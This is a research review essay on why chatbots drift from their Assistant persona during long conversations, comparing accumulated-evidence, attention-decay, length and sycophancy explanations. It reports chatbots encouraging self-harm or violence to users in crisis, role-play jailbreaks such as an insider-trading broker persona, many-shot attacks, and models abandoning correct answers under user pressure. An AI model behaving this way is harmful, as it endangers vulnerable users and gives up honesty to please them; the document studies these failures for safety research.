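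The chatbot responded inconsistently to people in crisis. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56.4% of them, and encouraged or facilitated it in response to 9.9%. In response to 82 messages about violence towards others, it encouraged violence a third of the time (though one passage gives 17%) and discouraged it about a sixth of the time. This inconsistency is only weak evidence that the earlier conversation mattered. Similar messages should usually get similar replies if the latest message determines the reply, but these messages varied, and a chatbot's replies are partly random.

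Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, used the same logs to test their own theory of how chatbots shift. They report that the share of undesirable content earlier in a conversation predicted an undesirable reply (odds ratio 4.73), as did undesirable content in the user's latest message (2.70). The larger odds ratio for earlier content does not show that history matters more. A conversation about a delusion may be undesirable throughout because of the user or the subject, and the earlier share would then predict the next reply even if earlier messages had no effect on the model.

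The median conversation in the logs had 14 messages and the mean was about 82, so a small number of very long conversations contain much of the text. Many users had hundreds of conversations over a few months, and some of them developed rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next. One user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, pasted it into several new conversations and revised it along the way. History therefore matters to the chatbot's character, since these rituals would be unnecessary if the character survived a new conversation unaided. But a short text seems to have been enough to bring the character back, or at least to satisfy the user, so it did not depend on the full history.

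### How easily does a model come back?

The clearest example of recovery in a single conversation comes from Lu and colleagues' insider-trading attack on Qwen 3 32B. The opening instruction immediately lowered the projection on the Assistant Axis. The projection fell further when the user asked about the broker's background, which required the model to invent a life story. It rose when the user asked how a hobby trader should do research, and after several such explanations it had returned to the Assistant's usual range. When the user then asked for help getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs, although it had consistently given unethical information before.

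Lu and colleagues read this as evidence of an Assistant attractor, a default state that the model tends to return to. The model moved up and down with the type of question, which fits the idea that the latest message matters most. But it took several explanations to bring the model back, as we would expect if each helpful reply added evidence for the Assistant. The model also had not recovered completely. It rarely gives harmful answers without a jailbreak, so if the passport question is typical, the instruction at the start of the conversation was still affecting its answers.

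The case is a single conversation, and the refusals may have had another cause. Helping with a fake passport is more obviously criminal than giving trading advice, so Qwen might have refused half the time even straight after the jailbreak. Asking the passport question before and after the practical questions would have shown how much difference the practical questions made.

*ContextEcho* tested a quicker remedy, inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens before the test question. The exchange reminded the model that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and gave an example of a properly formatted answer. This raised scores almost to the maximum in nearly all the models. But the test measures the model's stated preferences, and the reminder had just told it that it has none. The result shows that a model can still follow a new instruction after a long session,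 but not that its persona has returned. On four separate tests of output format, an exchange that did not mention the persona worked as well as the reminder.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, applied a stricter standard, though to factual questions rather than personas. A simulated user insisted on a wrong answer with growing force, then stopped. Shnaidman measured how much more probability the model gave the wrong answer afterward than it did in a conversation without pressure, and calls this difference hysteresis. The experiment covered 14 combinations of seven open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and two sets of questions.

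When the user asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure, the effect often shrank but did not disappear. With Mistral 7B, the wrong answer remained 25 percentage points more likely than normal on one set of questions and 66 points on the other. Remedies that kept the whole history, such as the user admitting the mistake or the model checking its own answer, restored normal behaviour in only two or three of the 14 combinations. A neutral summary that left out the user's insistence worked in 11, and deleting the history worked in all 14. In the five most affected combinations, which Shnaidman examined more closely, recovery improved as more of the pressure was removed but was complete only when none was left.

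This is consistent with slow recovery from accumulated evidence. But when Shnaidman left the history in place and added trustworthy evidence from the benchmark, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. A reliable source provides much more evidence about the right answer than a request to forget does. The *ContextEcho* reminder may have worked for a similar reason, since it gave the model the relevant answer. The drift in coding sessions persisted after summaries, but the effect of the user's pressure did not. The neutral summary removed the insistence that had caused the problem, whereas a summary of a coding session still includes the coding.

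### A default that pulls, or a lapse that lasts

In dynamics, an attractor is a state that a system returns to after a disturbance. The broker conversation doesn't clearly show that the Assistant persona is an attractor, because the user asked for the kind of help the Assistant normally provides. Those practical questions may have brought out the Assistant, just as the opening order brought out the broker. If the Assistant persona is an attractor, the model should return to it even when the user's messages favour neither persona.

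Conversations between two copies of one model come closer to testing this, because neither copy receives requests from a person. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The researchers tracked the meaning of each reply with text embeddings rather than the models' internal activations. The conversations began in a similar region of the embedding space and separated over time, as each model moved towards its own area. This also happened when the copies had no side to argue for, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

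The paper also scores how well separated the end points are, and counts any score above one as a sign of separation. A model's score is the average squared distance from its end points to those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of its own. That average squared distance equals the spread of the first model's end points, plus the spread of the second's, plus the squared distance between their centres. The score is therefore above one by construction, so passing the threshold doesn't show separation. Two models with identical end points would score two. Grok 4.1 scored 1.55 and Nemotron 1.50, so for these models the repeated runs are better evidence than the score.

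Even if the end points are real attractors, they need not be near the Assistant. The paper describes a 2025 Anthropic report on conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. In over 90% of them, the copies moved from philosophy to expressions of gratitude and then to messages made of symbols. If models returned to the Assistant unaided, two Assistants talking to each other should remain Assistants. When two different models talked, they also influenced each other. Claude Haiku drew the others towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced, so where a conversation settles depends on which models take part.

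*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an incident that further supports a pull towards the default. An agent that chatted on Discord as a character called Paul lost the system-level text that established this role, although the conversation still contained the persona. After an ordinary greeting, the agent wrote about Paul as someone else and denied that it could communicate through Discord. This suggests that in-character replies in the history are not enough to maintain a persona. A single message contradicting the agent then seemed to reverse the change, and it went back to speaking as Paul. The paper treats this apparent recovery with caution and tests separately whether the persona had returned.

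An older conjecture, the Waluigi effect, predicts that a model's default character is unstable. Cleo Nardo described it in a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong and named it after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. Nardo argued that training a model to play a well-behaved character makes the opposite character easier to bring out, and that conversations tend to end up with that character. In this argument, a villain can pretend to be helpful for a long time, but a genuinely helpful character never behaves like a villain, so after one bad reply no number of good replies can rule out the villain.

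Suppose the genuine Assistant gives one bad reply in 1,000 and a pretender gives one in ten. By Bayes' rule, a bad reply multiplies the odds of the pretender over the Assistant by 100. Each good reply afterwards multiplies those odds by 0.90, so it takes about 44 good replies to cancel the bad one. If the pretender gives only one bad reply in 100, a bad reply multiplies the odds by just ten, but it takes about 254 good replies to cancel. A lapse would be irreversible only if the Assistant never made mistakes. Training data contains plenty of assistants that make mistakes, so the strongest form of the conjecture is unlikely to hold.

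The experiments also count against the idea that drift builds up over a conversation. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, reckless replies in the model's own history rarely affected its answers to broader questions unless the user asked it to continue in the same way. Qwen at least partly dropped its role as the broker, even though the instruction to play it was still in the prompt. Soligo and colleagues found that models rarely recovered when they had to continue an extremely distressed reply, but those models were mid-reply and had no new message to respond to.

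A weaker form of the conjecture, that lapses take much longer to undo than to produce, could still be true. Shnaidman's results on wrong answers and the attacks by persistent users both suggest this. For personas, the only published path back along the Assistant Axis is for the broker, which did not pretend to be the Assistant. The conjecture is about a character that does pretend, and a few practical questions would not expose it because it could answer them as well as the Assistant.

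Researchers could test both ideas by moving a model away from the Assistant, with an attack in some conversations and an emotional exchange in others, and then having the user send neutral messages, such as remarks about the weather. Control conversations would start with the same neutral messages. If the projection rose towards the control value over several turns, that would support the idea that a default pulls the model back, and the speed of the rise would give an estimate of ρ. If the projection recovered after the attack but not after the emotional exchange, or the reverse, their effects would differ in how long they last, even if both had moved the model equally far along the axis.

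## Could length, forgotten instructions or a habit of agreeing explain both instead?

The history of a conversation affects a model's behaviour, but it could do so without changing the persona the model adopts. As a conversation grows, the prompt gets longer, the opening instructions end up further back, and the user has more chances to show what they want to hear. Any of these might lead to a harmful answer or an unhealthy companionship while the model is still playing the Assistant.

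### Do models forget their instructions?

An attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 200-token system prompt would get 20% of it in a 1,000-token conversation and 1% in a 20,000-token one. According to the attention decay explanation, instructions lose their force because the model attends to them less as the conversation gets longer.

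In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as one telling it to reply in French or be joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the answer still followed the system prompt. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 both became significantly less likely to follow their system prompts within eight rounds.

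Li and colleagues then measured how much attention a smaller Llama 2 model gave to its system prompt. In the attention head they show, the share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and fell sharply from one round to the next. If attention were spread evenly over the text, the share would have declined smoothly with every token, so new messages from the other speaker seem to matter more than the amount of text. They call attention decay a hypothesis because they saw only that it accompanied the loss of obedience, and they measured the two in models of different sizes. They also increased the attention given to the system prompt, which kept the model obedient and reduced its performance less than repeating the prompt before each message did. This is somewhat better evidence that attention plays a causal role.

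Forgetting doesn't explain another of their results, which is that the model under test gradually adopted the other copy's instruction as well. A model that had forgotten an order to write in French should go back to its usual manner, not become joyful like the other speaker. The model seems to have used its partner's text as a guide to its own behaviour.

Later work confirms that instructions lose influence. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites Robinette and colleagues (2026), who found that models of several architectures obey instructions less as conversations get longer, and Yan and colleagues (2024), who found that models eventually return to their default way of responding. But it also cites Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), who found that models still answered in character when asked directly, even though their spontaneous behaviour had moved away from the character. The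 models therefore still had access to the character description, so "forgetting" describes the change only loosely.

### Assigned characters fade towards the Assistant

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested whether this loss also affects personas. They assigned eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models from the Gemma, Qwen, Nemotron and Gemini families. Each conversation ran for more than 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes, while in others the user brought ordinary tasks taken from real chats, such as planning a trip or finding a shortbread recipe. They cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut.

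In both kinds of conversation, the characters' knowledge, style and consistency declined, and their scores on a personality questionnaire moved towards those of the same model without a character. The researchers found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished in-character answers from ordinary ones at the end of the full conversations than at the start. No conversation came close to filling a model's context window. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some.

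Safety changed in the same direction. At the start, models playing a character were more likely than usual to answer harmful requests, and they refused more of them as the conversation went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about hurting someone at the start and refused it after 102 rounds. These characters were not designed as attacks, but the result suggests that a jailbreak that only assigns a role should weaken over a conversation, as the insider-trading role did. It is also consistent with half of the prediction drawn from Marks and colleagues' essay, that a role the user asked for should wear off more easily than one the model drifted into.

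Attention decay accounts for this fading well. When the system prompt loses influence, the model should drop the vampire persona and return to the Assistant, which post-training has made its default. For the same reason, attention decay cannot explain how a model leaves the Assistant. Lu and colleagues gave their models no system prompt in the drift experiment, so there was no instruction to forget. The Assistant's character is in the weights, which are the same at turn 15 as at turn 1.

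Another possible explanation is that a model follows recent text, whatever its content. A recipe request would then draw a model playing a vampire towards the Assistant, and a confession would draw the Assistant towards a companion character. This accounts for both directions, but only by relying on the content of the recent text. Attention decay would explain why the old character fades, but not which character replaces it.

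The evidence account has the opposite difficulty. It predicts that task requests will bring the Assistant back, because such requests usually go to assistants. The characters did fade faster in task conversations, even after the researchers controlled for the number of tokens. But in the interviews, both the user's questions and the model's in-character replies were evidence for the character. If evidence adds up, a hundred rounds of it should have made Lestat more stable, but he faded. Some old information is probably lost along the way, and the belief dynamics model leaves this out.

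### Does the amount of text matter by itself?

Length could also weaken a model's behaviour without the model losing any particular instruction. The best test is to compare a long relevant history with an irrelevant one of the same length. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) did this with 38 American students, who each used GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks in one continuous conversation. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, and their histories averaged about 34,000 tokens.

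The researchers placed these histories before ten requests for personal advice. They based the requests on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. GPT-4o counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong. The researchers compared the histories with three alternatives: no history, unrelated conversations of the same length written by ChatGPT, and a short profile of the user distilled from the real history. The table gives the rate of sycophantic answers with no history and the estimated change, in percentage points, for each other condition.

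| Model | No history | Unrelated conversations | User's own history | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no significant change |

In Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, unrelated conversations had nearly the same effect as the user's own. Jain told MIT News that length may sometimes matter more than content (Zewe, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*). The profiles are evidence against length as the main cause, because they are much shorter than the histories and had a far larger effect in two of these three models. They also raised the rate by 33 points in Claude Sonnet 4, where the full history added only 2. However, the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect matters more than the facts about the user. GPT-5.1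 showed no significant change with either the history or the profile.

Unrelated conversations also add more than length. In them, a chatbot cheerfully does what its user asks dozens of times, which could itself make a model more accommodating. The result for Llama 4 Scout is less reliable than the others because the model produced gibberish after 55% of the unrelated histories and 38% of the real ones, and the researchers excluded those cases.

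Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating length. In their long attack prompts, meaningless text helped the attack about as much as harmful examples did. But the attacks depended on an adversarial instruction at the start, so length seems to weaken a model's resistance to an instruction it has already been given. That is a real safety risk, but length doesn't supply the instruction.

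In other tests, length alone does not explain the persona changes. In Berczi and colleagues' tests, 90 examples about bird names did not change the persona. Lu and colleagues' coding conversations had the same 15-turn limit as their therapy conversations but shifted the models' personas much less.

### A habit of agreeing

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the most serious rival explanation for drift in emotional conversations, because endorsing an isolated user's plan to live off-grid is a kind of agreement. It comes partly from training that rewards the replies people prefer. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who traced sycophancy partly to human preference for agreement, and Perez and colleagues, who found that it grows with model size and with this kind of training.

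Pressure can change a model's answers while its persona stays the same. Suppose the Assistant speaks 98% of the time, whether the user sounds undecided or insists on a risky plan. It endorses the plan 2% of the time when the user sounds undecided and 30% of the time when the user insists. Another character speaks the remaining 2% of the time and endorses the plan 90% of the time either way. The total endorsement rate rises from about 4% to 31%. The total would also reach 31% if the Assistant still endorsed the plan only 2% of the time but the other character spoke a third of the time.

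The rate of agreement cannot distinguish a changed persona from a habit of agreeing, but a question on which the user has shown no preference can. A changed persona should affect that answer too, while a habit of agreeing would have no user preference to reflect. *ContextEcho* asked such questions after coding sessions, and most of its models answered differently. None of the users in those sessions had pressed the model to have a favourite programming language.

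Much apparent agreement may not depend on the user. *Not One Belief* separates the effect of a user's disagreement from the effect of the alternative answer the user states, and finds that the stated answer accounts for almost all of the effect on short factual questions. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) finds that a wrong answer in the prompt moved models 91.6% of the time with no speaker attached, and 51.3% of the time when one named speaker gave it. With six assertions, the figures were 74.7% and 62.7%. Copying whatever answer is in the text would explain this without any wish to please or any persona.

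How a user words a disagreement can also affect which answers a model abandons. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), models answered arithmetic problems and then a user disagreed with them. When the user sounded fairly confident, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no new working, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. When the user only expressed doubt, it abandoned wrong answers more readily. Claude Sonnet 5 and two Gemini Flash models abandoned wrong answers more readily even when the user sounded confident. So models sometimes give way out of deference and sometimes because they have rechecked their work.

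A habit of agreeing could explain drift only if it grew during a conversation. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of this by Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona. They wrote 100 false statements, such as that all fungi are plants, and sent each one to seven models 50 times in a single conversation. GPT-3.5 affirmed three of the statements at first and 18 by the fiftieth repetition. Across all turns, GPT-3.5 affirmed falsehoods in 12.3% of its responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1% and the other five models in less than 1.5%.

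The effect built up in GPT-3.5, but not smoothly. Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* reports that the model switched repeatedly between rejecting and accepting the claim in 34 of its 100 conversations. A steadily growing belief or habit of agreeing would not produce this pattern, although random variation around even odds would produce some of it. The effect was small in the other models, as it should be under Bayes' rule, because the fiftieth repetition of a claim adds no information to the first.

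Arguing had a different effect from repeating. The researchers also used a sequence of 33 increasingly forceful messages that ended in insults. Most models agreed less, and the rate for GPT-3.5 fell to 2.6%, according to Inc. Russia. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1% to 22.2%, though its sarcasm made some replies hard to classify, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform*. When the researchers showed models their own false answers in a new conversation, four of the seven corrected all of them, so for those models the error depended on the surrounding conversation. All seven models are now old.

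Models can also give in immediately. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models gave up many correct answers about climate change, most of them at the first objection. If that objection came late in a conversation, an observer could easily mistake the sudden change for gradual drift.

In persona attacks, a habit of agreeing would mean going along with the role the user asks for, much like the role-play objection to the experiments with facts about Hitler. This explains why reckless replies in a model's history mattered little to Gemini and Grok until the user asked the model to continue in the same way. It explains many-shot attacks less well, because the number and variety of the examples change the answer while the final question stays the same. The model would have to infer what the user wants from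 the examples, so it would again be drawing a conclusion from accumulated evidence, this time about the user.

Jain and colleagues found some direct evidence that a model's inferences about its user affect what it says. They had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain ten political topics with and without a student's history, and each student rated how closely the explanations matched their own views. The history by itself made no significant difference, but when a model could describe the student's politics very accurately, the ratings rose by a quarter to a half of a point on a four-point scale. A model's belief about the user can therefore change how it talks, and most drift experiments do not separate this effect from that of a belief about its own persona.

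Agreement and drift may also differ inside the model, since the direction for deferring to authoritative sources in *Authority Bias in Language Models* had almost nothing in common with the Assistant Axis. But deferring to a source is different from agreeing with a user. A fairer test would be to extract a direction from models that give in to users and project the therapy conversations onto it.

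### What a reminder can show

If a model drifts from its persona because its instructions have lost influence, repeating them should restore the persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares several ways of repeating them in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four language models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. With no intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns, so the assigned character largely disappeared.

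Some interventions repeated the full description of the student, and others used two sentences to tell the model to remember it. The researchers sent either kind on a fixed schedule or whenever the ratings had moved too far from their starting value. In a further version, another model compared the current ratings with the original ones and wrote a specific instruction about the behaviours that had gone missing or become excessive. Each message stayed in the prompt for only the next reply.

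Repeating the full description slowed the decline by 35% to 38%, and the short reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. Using the ratings to decide when to give them worked no better overall than a fixed schedule. The specific instruction slowed the decline by 87%, but the average still fell from 26.6 to 18.9.

If the model were simply forgetting, the full description should work better than the specific instruction, because it puts everything the model originally knew about the student right next to the question. But the specific instruction worked much better, and it included a report on how the model's behaviour had changed, which the model had never had. The researchers can't say which feature of the specific instruction made the difference, because they used it only with triggered timing and had another model write it afresh each time.

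The benefit of the reminders was also short-lived. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points on average between checkpoints when no reminder was sent, but fell by about half a point or rose slightly after a reminder. Some of this difference comes from the steep decline at the start, before any reminder could take effect. Still, the replies the model gave after reminders stayed in the conversation. If a model's own replies were strong evidence about its character, these should have slowed the decline for longer.

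A successful reminder is weak evidence about the cause because it restores an instruction that has lost influence, gives the model new evidence about who should be speaking, and shows an agreeable model what the user wants. The exchange that restored most models' scores in *ContextEcho* is ambiguous in the same way. A reminder that failed would be stronger evidence, particularly if the model could still describe its instructions accurately when asked.

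Researchers could compare reminders with neutral text of the same length, and leave the reminders in the prompt to see how long their effect lasts. Li and colleagues increased a model's attention to its opening instructions, and researchers could do the same in emotional conversations that begin with a system prompt. If the model still drifted away from the Assistant, attention decay would not be the cause.

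### What each rival predicts

| Test | Attention decay | Length alone | Agreement with the user | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant filler | Assigned roles fade, but a model with no instructions stays the same | The same change as with relevant text of equal length | No change, because the user has taken no position | Jain and colleagues found 5 to 15 points more agreement in three models. In *ContextEcho*, 17 of 23 models drifted more after a real session than after filler. |
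| Reminders | Recovery while the reminder is recent | Little effect, because the prompt is still long | Recovery if the reminder shows what the user wants | In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, fixed messages slowed fading by 22% to 38% and specific ones by 87%. None stopped it. |
| Emotional topic in a short chat | No change without instructions to lose | No change | Change if the user seeks closeness or approval | Lu and colleagues found large movement in therapy conversations of up to 15 turns and little in coding. The effect of a single emotional message is untested. |
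| Planted examples | Safety instructions weaken whatever the examples contain | Harmless examples work as well as harmful ones | Change only if the examples show what the user wants | Anil and colleagues found that varied examples carried over to a new kind of harm and narrow ones did not. Kim and colleagues found that meaningless text worked about as well on Llama models after an adversarial instruction. |
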